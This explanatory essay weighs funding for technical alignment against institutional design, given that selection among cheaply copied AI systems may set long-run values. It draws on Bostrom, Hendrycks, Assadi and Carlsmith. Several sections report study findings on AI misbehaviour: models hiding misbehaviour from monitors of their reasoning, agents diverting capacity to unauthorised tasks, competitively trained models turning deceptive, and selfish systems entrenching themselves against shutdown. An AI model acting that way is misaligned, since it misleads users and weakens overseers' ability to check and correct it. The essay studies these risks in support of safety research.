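# Economics and institutional design or technical alignment: research priorities if selection among copied minds shapes long-run values

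## The choice between two kinds of research

A funder who wants advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to go well for people, and who has money for one more research programme, has two broad options. The programme can work on giving AI systems the right values, or on the economic rules under which copies of those systems will compete for money, computing power and customers. The choice is hard because of an argument in Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that, once minds are software, competition among copies may determine which values survive, whatever values the first copies had.

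### Copy-selection

An AI system is a set of files, which cost almost nothing to copy. A system that earns more than its computers cost can pay for more copies, or give its owner a reason to do so. Owners tend to switch off systems that lose money. In copy-selection, cheaply copied minds that gain more resources make more copies, so their traits and values spread.

Selection among copied minds is a case of natural selection, so it can happen without any human or machine wanting the outcome. It requires the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970 and that Boudry and Friederich discuss for AI in *The Selfish Machine?*: members of a population must differ from one another (variation), copies must resemble their originals (inheritance), and the differences must affect how many copies each member leaves (unequal reproduction).

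Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, combined all three ingredients in a small experiment. Twenty AI workers, all running on the same language model, answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Every worker began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When a worker's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it and picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. A language model then wrote a variation of the parent's prompt for a new worker.

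In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a newcomer. In another, errors were free but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. Workers there used about 310 tokens a problem at the start, so they lost about 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Average accuracy over ten runs of each version started at 37%, then rose to 94% in the market that charged for errors and fell to 10% in the one that charged for tokens. The prompts that survived in the second market had lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of its ten runs, every worker left at the end descended from a single founder. The experimenters also ran a version with no payments and random removals. Accuracy there rose to 67%, though with only ten runs that rise could be due to chance. Because accuracy did not fall in that version,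 the rewriting of prompts does not explain the collapse in the second market.

The underlying model, including whatever its developer had trained into it, stayed the same in both markets, and nobody told the workers what the market rewarded. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore connect their result to the question of whether aligning a model is enough to control the systems that people build on it. But the experimenters did the copying themselves, and the trait that shifted was the work habit of writing out the steps, which is quite different from honesty or concern for people.

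Outside the laboratory, the ingredients of selection mostly appear separately. On the platform iLands, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) must pay for their own computing. Dagens PS, in *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för "överlevnad"*, reported more than 89,000 agents there in early October 2026, and 173 that had gone dormant by September because their money ran out. These agents survive unequally, but survival alone passes nothing on to new agents. The Automaton experiment comes closer to combining the ingredients. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet that must earn its running costs and can spend its profit on a copy of itself with its own wallet.

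In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" To answer, regulators would check for the whole loop: copying, prompts or memories that persist from one copy to the next, ways of varying them, pressures such as market performance, and access to outside resources.

### What counts as each kind of research

Technical alignment is research on making an AI system have, keep and act on the aims its designers intend. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised in 2016, is a standard example. In it, a person and a machine work toward the same goal, but only the person knows the goal, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. Soares and colleagues asked in 2015 why it is hard to build a system that stays open to correction. In *The Coevolution and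 Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe a later experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and kept doing it.

Institutional design is research on the rules, markets, laws and agreements that reward some behaviours over others. Much of it is economics. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), for instance, models firms that hand part of their production to AI agents. Each agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a score the agent can raise by diverting capacity to an unauthorised task. Diverting more capacity raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Each investor takes that probability as given, although investors together raise it. Market prices limit diversion a little, because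 as total output falls, useful AI services become more profitable at the margin and agents have less reason to divert capacity. The policy question is whether a government could make society better off by holding AI investment below the market level.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) is more hopeful about markets. It models many AI systems whose designers each tried to match the user's interests but erred in a random direction. With enough systems, the errors nearly cancel, and the average of the systems' goals comes close to the user's own. The proof requires the errors to be independent. A thousand copies of one model would all err in the same direction, so the result is much less reassuring when models are easy to copy.

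Some projects involve both kinds of research. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, simulates AI farmers who trade hops and barley to make beer, then decide how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in new farms. Each farmer follows a short written constitution. Writing principles into an AI system is ordinary technical alignment, but Chassang wants to know which principles survive once the farms that expand fastest replace the rest, so for budgeting purposes the project counts as institutional design. A workable rule is to classify a project as technical alignment if it measures how one system behaves and as institutional design if it measures which systems spread.

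### From emulated brains to AI agents

The argument about copies began with emulations. An emulation, or em, is a software copy of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Bostrom calls the process uploading and describes one way to do it: freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, reconstruct the map of neurons and their connections, and run the resulting model on a large enough computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain. But emulations were useful in theory because an em would start out wanting roughly what a person wants, so a theorist could ask what competition would do to it without first guessing how AI would work. The economist Robin Hanson analysed them this way from 1994 onward.

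But the argument doesn't depend on where the software came from. Bostrom noted in 2004 that AI systems, like uploads, could reproduce almost instantly, and Shulman's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) treated both as software that anyone could copy cheaply. Of the two, only AI agents exist so far. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

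The argument changes in places when its subject is AI systems rather than ems. An em inherits a human's values, while an AI system starts with whatever values its training produced, so its designers have more to choose and more to get wrong. Variation is also faster. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems could pass on traits they acquire and improve themselves by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations.

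### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom describes two futures in which technology and wealth keep growing but what people value disappears. He uses them to argue against the comforting belief that evolution, having produced minds and culture, will keep producing things worth having.

In the first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads find it cheaper to buy abilities than to maintain their own. They rent arithmetic from one specialist module and language from another, and eventually hand over decisions about their own lives. Uploads that keep doing their own thinking lose ground to those that outsource it. The result may be an immensely capable economy with no conscious beings left in it to benefit. Bostrom concedes that human-sized bundles of abilities might prove the most efficient, but sees no strong reason to count on it.

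In the milder case, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious, but love, play, art and friendship no longer help anyone compete, so the population fills up with minds that do nothing but drudgery.

Bostrom argues that average income can rise, as it has over the last two centuries, only while the economy grows faster than the population. In his account this has happened by accident, because people don't much want as many children as they could have, and children take about fifteen years to mature. Software minds could be copied without that delay, and selection would multiply whichever minds want copies. A population of freely copying uploads might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall toward the cost of running an upload.

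Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as displays of their owner's quality, the way the peacock's tail does. An auditor could inspect a piece of software directly, which would take less effort than judging it by a performance.

Bostrom uses the word "eudaemonic" for agents that keep consciousness and its pleasures, and finds only two ways to save them. One is to prevent other kinds of agent from arising, which is close to what is now called technical alignment. The other is to change the fitness function, meaning the relation between an agent's traits and the number of copies it leaves, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. This is institutional design. Bostrom argues that prevention can play only a supporting role. Error-correcting codes can stop random copying mistakes, but minds also change by learning, by enhancement and by recombining their parts,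 and some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. The point about people alive today is weaker for AI than for brain emulations, because developers choose the starting population of AI systems in a way that nobody could choose the starting population of people.

Changing the fitness function by taxing efficient minds would reduce output, so a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would start again among countries. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control the process, meaning a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule. The term covers more than world government. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) includes a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, but also a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code whose followers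 favour one another strongly enough that everyone else finds it worthwhile to join. He also warns that if a singleton turns out badly, there is no better-run rival to overtake it or to show its subjects an alternative.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that unguided competition leads to these futures. Bostrom saw no strong reason for or against that assumption, and left open what anyone should do about it now. Not everyone accepts that a singleton is the only way to avoid these futures. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists world government as one of three conditions that could each, in principle, hold off such competition.

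### Two rival inferences

If the argument is at least partly right, one inference is that aligning individual systems matters less than it seems, and that a funder should study the rules they compete under. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that if some developers build altruistic AI systems and others build less altruistic ones, the less altruistic ones win. Lo and Zhao use a formal model to reach a more qualified conclusion. In their model, an AI lineage that helps people bears the full burden of helping, while every lineage, including the selfish ones, benefits from a thriving human population. Helpfulness lasts only if people single out the helpful systems for support, such as restoring them after a failure, and only while AI still needs that support. If people impose alignment by controlling which systems may run, it erodes after the controls end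 unless some such incentive replaces them.

The other inference is that early AI systems may settle the rules, so a funder should align them first. By the time laws and agreements on copying matter, AI systems may be doing much of the work of drafting and enforcing them, as well as designing their own successors. If these systems have the wrong aims, good institutional research will go unused or serve the wrong ends. Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a benevolent superintelligent machine, and making such a machine benevolent is a technical alignment problem.

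People also still have a strong influence on selection. In the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), they cannot control which successor programs an AI system proposes, but they can control which ones get computers to run on. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility as easily as for strength. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Developing better ways to look inside a system would help find such failures, and that is again a technical task.

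However, an early period of human control does not automatically favour technical work. Lo and Zhao also want people to act while they can still shape how AI evolves, but by building lasting incentives. The two inferences differ on what can last beyond this period. According to the first, well-aligned systems are a temporary advantage that competition will erode unless rules already protect it, whereas according to the second, those systems are the means of establishing lasting rules.

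## Judging whether selection will set long-run values

To choose between technical alignment and institutional design, a funder needs only a rough probability that selection among copied minds will set long-run values. Assadi combines smaller judgements to estimate the probability of what he calls an "evolutionary future", one that competition produces and that almost no one would have chosen.

Such a future isn't bad by definition, and some cases that resemble it don't count. If rival powers agree to a compromise that fully satisfies none of them, they have still chosen their future, because the result is one they would have accepted in bargaining. If a government makes firms compete because it likes the results, it has chosen that competition.

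Competition might settle into a stable pattern once technology stops advancing, with whatever wins at that level of technology continuing to win. Competition might also change what the competitors value. If someone then stopped it, the remaining minds would make their choices using the values it had given them. Assadi's example is a population of digital minds, as in Bostrom's two scenarios.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

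Assadi's three conditions are a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage. Any one of them might be enough.

A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants in the long run. It might arise as national elites merge, or through conquest after one country's growth speeds up. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar jump starting from 15% could leave one country with nearly all of it. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and this one would also have to last. Even a million years is only a tiny part of the time that Earth can support life.

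Strong multilateral coordination could do the same job without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Countries later coordinated in a similar way to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreements are much harder to keep when cheating is hard to see. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking code for a device that inspects nuclear warheads, and the winning program would have let an object with very little fissile material pass as a real warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this because systems like today's may be about as hard to read, even for themselves, as human brains are for people.

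A group with a strong defensive advantage could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. The Andaman Islanders kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years after farming had spread across the continents, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which might protect their inhabitants in the same way.

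If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If a reader puts these at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is about 0.34. Humanity might also go extinct, or lose control to AI systems, before competition can shape long-run values, so Assadi multiplies by the probability that neither happens. With a 20% chance of extinction or AI takeover, 0.34 becomes 0.27.

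The true figure could be higher, because a condition can hold without helping. A world government, for example, might choose not to restrain competition. The figure could also be lower, because the formula assumes that competition without any of the three conditions always leads to an outcome almost no one would have chosen. Most of the disagreement about copy-selection is about how likely that outcome is. A reader who doubts that it is certain can multiply by its probability as a fourth factor. At 50%, the 0.27 falls to about 0.13.

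Assadi concludes that a reader can dismiss the possibility that selection will set long-run values only if they are very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold. Moderate confidence in each condition is enough for this. If a reader gives each one a 63% chance of holding if the earlier ones fail, the chance that all three fail is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%.

Even if selection is likely to set long-run values, how much to spend on the problem also depends on tractability. Assadi measures tractability as the difference between the risk if nobody acts and the risk if people make an effort, and suspects that it is low here. If competition usually overrides deliberate decisions, it may well override a decision to restrain competition.

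### Farming, and practices that persist anyway

Assadi's main historical case is the spread of farming. Farming produces more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers, who moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet the early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi points out that nobody could have chosen otherwise, because people in the Stone Age couldn't coordinate across continents.

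This is good evidence that competition can impose a way of life on nearly everyone, but weaker evidence that the result lasts or stays bad. Industry later transformed the farming societies, and most people alive today are richer and live longer than almost anyone before them.

Many practices that look like handicaps have also survived in recent history. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and so they lose working hours and spend more on medical care because of pollution. Some constitutions and religious customs have lasted for centuries with no obvious competitive benefit. If selection were as strong as the farming case suggests, it should have removed more of these practices by now.

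Assadi gives two reasons why this slack might not last. First, population growth, which Bostrom also feared, could eventually use up the surplus income that pays for costly practices. Second, selection would have more time to work if technological progress slowed. So far, technology has changed too fast for an institution suited to one level of technology to spread before the next level arrives.

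Copied minds would weaken the protection that fast technological change provides. Hendrycks notes that selection depends on the number of generations, and that many generations of AI systems could pass within minutes. Selection among them could then finish between one technological change and the next, even if progress never slowed.

### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

Farming shows that competition can override what people want, but it doesn't show which traits competition would favour in AI. In 2023 Hendrycks predicted that the most influential AI agents would be selfish. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense.

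The argument has two premises, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Companies and armies compete, so they hand more decisions to AI systems and check them less, until survival in the market matters more than designers' intentions in determining which designs spread. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this, so the premise is close to a claim that Assadi's conditions will fail.

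The other premise is that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent may behave lawfully nearly all the time, but it has more options, so it does better on the rare occasions when breaking the law pays. Similarly, a system that has become part of a firm's daily operations is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to switch off.

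Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The systems that replaced such programs learn for themselves, perform far better and are much harder to understand. This history supports the first premise, since developers gave up transparency to get performance, but it offers little evidence for the second. Opaque systems spread because they were useful, and nothing in this history shows that selfish systems spread faster than helpful ones.

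The Price equation, on which Hendrycks also relies, makes it clear what evidence would. It describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The trait is z, such as how much a system helps people, w is the number of copies the system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is the covariance of z and w, which is negative if helpful systems leave fewer copies. The second term covers transmission, where Δz is the difference in z between a copy and its original.

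Small differences in copying rates compound quickly. If helpful and selfish systems start in equal numbers and the selfish ones leave 2% more copies per generation, they outnumber the helpful ones by about seven to one after 100 generations, which is less than two years if a generation takes a week. The 2% is the share of growth that helpful systems give up by serving human interests instead of their own expansion. But if customers pay for helpfulness and helpful systems leave 2% more copies, the helpful ones end up ahead by the same margin. Hendrycks's second premise is therefore a claim about the sign of the first term, and we can't settle it with general facts about lions and parasites. The second term matters too, because developers who retrain every new copy to be helpful can offset some selection.

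### Copying the winner's strategy

Hendrycks argues that selfish systems win because they do things that helpful ones won't. But an agent with good aims could gather resources exactly as a selfish one does, and differ only in how it uses them in the end. The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy in this way, and so have no inherent disadvantage. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses how far this claim holds for AI.

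The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Applied to resources, the idea is a symmetry argument. Ten groups might start out equally rich, nine with humane aims and one that wants only to make paperclips. If the nine gather resources the same way the tenth does, each group can expect about a tenth of the total, so humane aims end up directing about nine tenths of it.

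People don't have to remain competitive as workers for this to succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined the assumption in 2025, distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. An elderly art collector can hire a strong young guard. The guard does the work, the collector decides what the work is for, and the paintings stay safe. Similarly, AI systems might do all the competing for people who could not compete themselves. This depends on technical alignment having succeeded, just as the collector depends on the guard not wanting the paintings for himself.

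Agents with good values would also need patience. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and can both earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fifth of its earnings on art, leisure and charity and so grows at 4%. After 500 years, the first group is about 120 times as rich as the second. If the second group postpones its spending, it keeps pace. Groups could therefore compete hard at first and turn to what they care about once they were safe from rivals, an idea Assadi traces to Carl Shulman in 2012 and Christiano in 2013.

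The plan works only if a safe time comes, which depends on Assadi's third condition, a strong defensive advantage. The group also has to keep its values throughout the competition, and people have to be willing to give up consumption now for benefits they may never see. Assadi calls that willingness uncertain. Some people would probably sell out early or hand their resources to a badly aligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and a system that defers to its owner's wishes will carry out such mistakes too.

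### Where copying fails

Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. The most worrying case is an agent that values growth for its own sake. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn nearly all the resources there to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wants resources for anything else, such as making paperclips, could match that speed only by burning the resources it wanted to use.

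Moral constraints are another handicap. If lying, exploitation or tyranny is the most effective way to gain power, an agent that refuses to use them cannot copy the winning strategy. Making even one exception would do harm by the agent's own standards, though not by a rival's. An agent that cares about people also has to protect their fragile bodies, which need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while its competitors do not. Competitors can also save money by not checking whether their copies keep the same values, and save time by not reflecting before they act.

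How much these failures matter depends on which competitors will exist. One can always imagine values that would beat a given opponent, and Carlsmith admits that being free to pick the opponent makes the case look stronger than it is. Nobody has a reason to build an agent that wants only to expand, so such values are more likely to develop gradually. A system that values money or computing power a little for its own sake may gather slightly more of it than one that values it only as a means, and selection could strengthen the tendency over many generations.

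It is also unclear how bad the result would be. Agents that only want to grow would still have to solve hard problems and build complicated machines, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, their world would still contain conscious minds. Carlsmith treats this as an open question, but thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly turn out so badly that nobody should simply let it run.

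### Wasteful races and rivals who can't bargain

These failures differ from wasteful races, though discussions of competition often conflate the two. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, and both would be better off with fewer. The same could happen in space if several parties used up most of their resources to claim territory before anyone else. All sides want such a race to end but lack a way to trust each other, so better monitoring, binding commitments and neutral enforcement can all help.

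A treaty doesn't help against an agent that values expansion for its own sake. Two agents that want different kinds of paperclips could agree to stop wasting metal, whereas an agent that wants expansion gains nothing from agreeing to expand less. Holding back in the hope that it will do the same only lets it expand further. The remaining options are to prevent such agents from arising, to keep them from growing powerful, or to rely on defences that need so few resources that these agents can't take much.

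This distinction affects how to divide research effort. If the main danger is wasteful races, research on coordination addresses it directly, and everyone involved has a reason to use the results. If the danger is agents that can't bargain, somebody has to control which minds come into existence. That takes technical knowledge of what an AI system values and an institution with the power to act on that knowledge. If the institution turned out badly, no rival could replace it, which is the risk Bostrom saw in a singleton.

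### Evidence from present-day models

Nobody can yet observe long-run selection among minds that copy themselves, but researchers can observe whether rewarding AI systems for beating competitors makes them less honest. The answer bears on the sign of the first term in the Price equation.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each item, a model wrote two versions of the message, and 20 simulated audience members, played by GPT-4o-mini, each picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority chose. In a second method, which they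 call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both versions. GPT-4o, a stronger model, then compared each message with the source material and flagged false or harmful content.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeds 50%, and the last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

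| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Flagged behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
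| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but in five of these six rows they became less truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% rise in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For Llama, the 14% is about three more misleading pitches per thousand, which is less than the variation between GPT-4o's repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches. Three pitches in a thousand also can't explain a gain of six percentage points, so most of the improvement in sales must have come from something other than lies that GPT-4o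 could detect. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen on social media, where the rate of disinformation nearly tripled and repeated checks gave similar results.

How much honesty suffered depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic facts instead of life stories, the models improved at winning by at least as much on average. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% relative to the untrained models. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

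The gains carry over to real people. In a test, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56%).

The experiment models selection on a small scale, with different versions, an audience that picks between them, and training that passes on the winner's features. It shows that pressure to win can reduce honesty even when nobody asks for dishonesty. But researchers did the picking and retraining, there was only one pass of training, and no population of rivals multiplied or died out. The audience also couldn't catch a lie. Simulated buyers never received the product, so they couldn't return it or warn anyone else. El and Zou suggest that real users, who have outside knowledge and can penalise false claims, might reduce the effect.

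In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, and the client saw only what the bidders said. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions didn't mention deception, win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, although the agents' abilities hadn't changed. The share of conversational turns containing deception rose for every model, including from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

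However, every model told at least one falsehood in at least 84% of its sessions before any revision, so the experiment mostly shows agents that already lied often becoming more persuasive. Ying and colleagues also asked some agents to revise toward honesty, and these could win too, with Gemini winning every contract. But by the paper's count, Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session with honesty guidance, compared with about 3.7 for agents without it, so it's doubtful that honesty explains the wins.

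Their finding about new situations is more troubling for optimists. When agents took a strategy learned in one scenario into nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies that encouraged deception, while Qwen won only 67% of the time with an honest one. Exaggeration works almost anywhere because, unlike an honest bid, it doesn't have to fit the facts of the case. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better. Their experiment can't establish that, because it involved a single revision and no population of competing agents. They acknowledge that the simulation may not capture how reputations develop over time.

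Bargaining experiments also support this, though the effects are modest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that agents trained only to get good deals became more deceptive, even though the training didn't specifically reward deception. Their language stayed bland, but their offers were bad enough that the other side should have walked away. When the trained agents bargained with each other, their combined outcome was worse, so this is a wasteful race that coordination could end. An ordinary language model could detect the deception, so a marketplace could in principle police it.

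*PieArena* (2026) covers 3,270 negotiations between AI agents. Agents that lied more than the other side tended to get a larger share of the deal, by about 3 percentage points for each extra lie per message, or just under 2 points for a typical difference in lying. Agents with a better reputation tended to get a smaller share, by nearly 2 points for a typical lead in reputation score. These are correlations, so the agents that lied more may have done better because they bargained harder in other ways.

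*Think Before You Lie* (2026), however, finds that models become more likely to recommend honesty the longer they reason about a choice, and that small disturbances easily turn deceptive answers back into honest ones. Selection may therefore start from models that lean toward honesty, which would slow any drift. But the study did not reward models for beating a competitor, and such rewards produced the drift elsewhere.

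Together, these experiments make it fairly likely that competition pushes today's models toward deception when the other side cannot check claims or remember past dealings. They provide much weaker evidence about whether competition would still have this effect in markets where customers can do both, and almost none about values over centuries.

### Observations that should move the estimate

Adding memory to these experiments would provide the most useful new evidence. If agents dealt with the same clients fifty times, with refunds and public reviews, and still drifted toward deception, a reader should raise the fourth factor considerably. The reader should lower it if honest agents overtook the others after a few rounds. Results on larger and newer models would also help, since El and Zou used small models that are now old.

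The estimate also depends on how much deployed agents differ and who decides to copy them. In Hendrycks's optimistic story, one careful developer sells a well-aligned system so cheaply that nobody builds a rival, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. Heavy concentration in the AI market would therefore lower the estimate, but only somewhat, because differences in prompts were enough for selection to act on in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. Agents that spend their own earnings on copies, as the Automaton experiment allows, would raise the estimate more than agents whose owners approve each copy.

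The main test of Assadi's conditions is whether governments can verify limits on AI that each would profit from breaking. An inspection system that survived determined attempts to fool it would lower the estimated chance that selection sets long-run values much more than a signed declaration would. Cheap, reliable defence against attacks by more powerful rivals would also lower it. Evidence that models trained to gather resources come to pursue them even when the resources no longer serve any task would raise it, and would shift concern from wasteful races to agents that can't bargain.

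Firms' own rules also show whether a costly practice can survive competition. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign statements through OpenAI's public service, OpenAI's safety checks rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. If OpenAI keeps turning that business away while competitors accept it, selection is weaker than Hendrycks feared. If it drops the rule to keep up, that is a reason to raise the estimate of selection's strength.

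## Estimating how long technical alignment can still decide the outcome

Selection takes time, even if it eventually determines which values survive. A funder who expects strong selection among copies could therefore still back technical alignment, hoping that well-aligned systems will settle the rules before competition erodes their values. The alignment window is the period in which the values given to AI systems can still decide the long-run outcome. Its usefulness depends on how soon someone could make those values permanent and how fast competition would erode them until then.

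### Making early values permanent

Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions are safe from change for a very long time. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could bring this about. The paper calls a feature of the world locked in once the range of ways it might turn out has become much narrower, though the feature can still change within that range.

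The philosopher William MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) with the example of a country or alliance that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can, to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It puts the AGI in charge of soldiers and police, which by then are mostly machines built to obey the same text. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. Systems that learn on the job may drift, so it occasionally reloads an original copy to check the ones in service. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

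Earlier rulers could not preserve their aims indefinitely because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, and their written laws conveyed only part of what they intended. Assadi accepts that AGI could remove these obstacles, because it need not age, can correct errors in its own files and can return to an earlier version if its goals shift. Two rival countries could also use AGI in this way to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would comply with it.

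All of this depends on technical alignment, because somebody has to know how to give an AGI a chosen aim and how to tell from its internal workings whether it still has that aim. If they get the aim wrong, the stored copies preserve the mistake as accurately as they would have preserved the right aim.

However, exact copying doesn't protect values from competition. In the Price equation, it shrinks the transmission term, which covers differences between a copy and its original, but not the term for unequal copying. If perfect copies of an honest system earn less than perfect copies of a dishonest one, their share of the population still shrinks. The constitution in MacAskill's example survives because a dominant power stops anyone from building rivals to the AGI that enforces it. He also considers a world with no dominant power, in which defence is so much easier than attack that each group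 keeps what it has. Assadi thinks these are two of the conditions that could hold off competition, so the bet on an alignment window isn't independent of them.

The window could close before AGI-run institutions exist. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That figure is a judgement, and it supports early action more than it supports technical work in particular. Many of the events he has in mind are institutional, such as one country becoming dominant or somebody deciding who gets which star systems.

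### The dispute over sudden takeoff

MacAskill thinks a dominant power is likely, partly because he expects an intelligence explosion, in which better AI improves AI research, which then produces still better AI. A small lead could then become decisive. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in 2008 and again at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with smarter-than-human AI, pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team combines some deep insights of its own with published ones and builds an AI that can rewrite its own program. Each rewrite makes the AI better at the next one. He saw no reason for this to stall near the human level, because human thinking has many visible flaws and an AI could surpass it just by correcting them.

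Hanson calculated that such a system would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind some years of work up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before the AI could build advanced nanotechnology, and the rest after that. Hanson's deeper objection was that farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster, but the places that had them first gained only a modest advantage, because they needed trading partners and other people could copy them. He attributed about half of farming's spread to locals who copied the farmers and had children with them.

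Hanson granted that the arrival of humans was different, because humans displaced their competitors and had little to trade with them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether advanced AI will be more like the Industrial Revolution or the arrival of humans.

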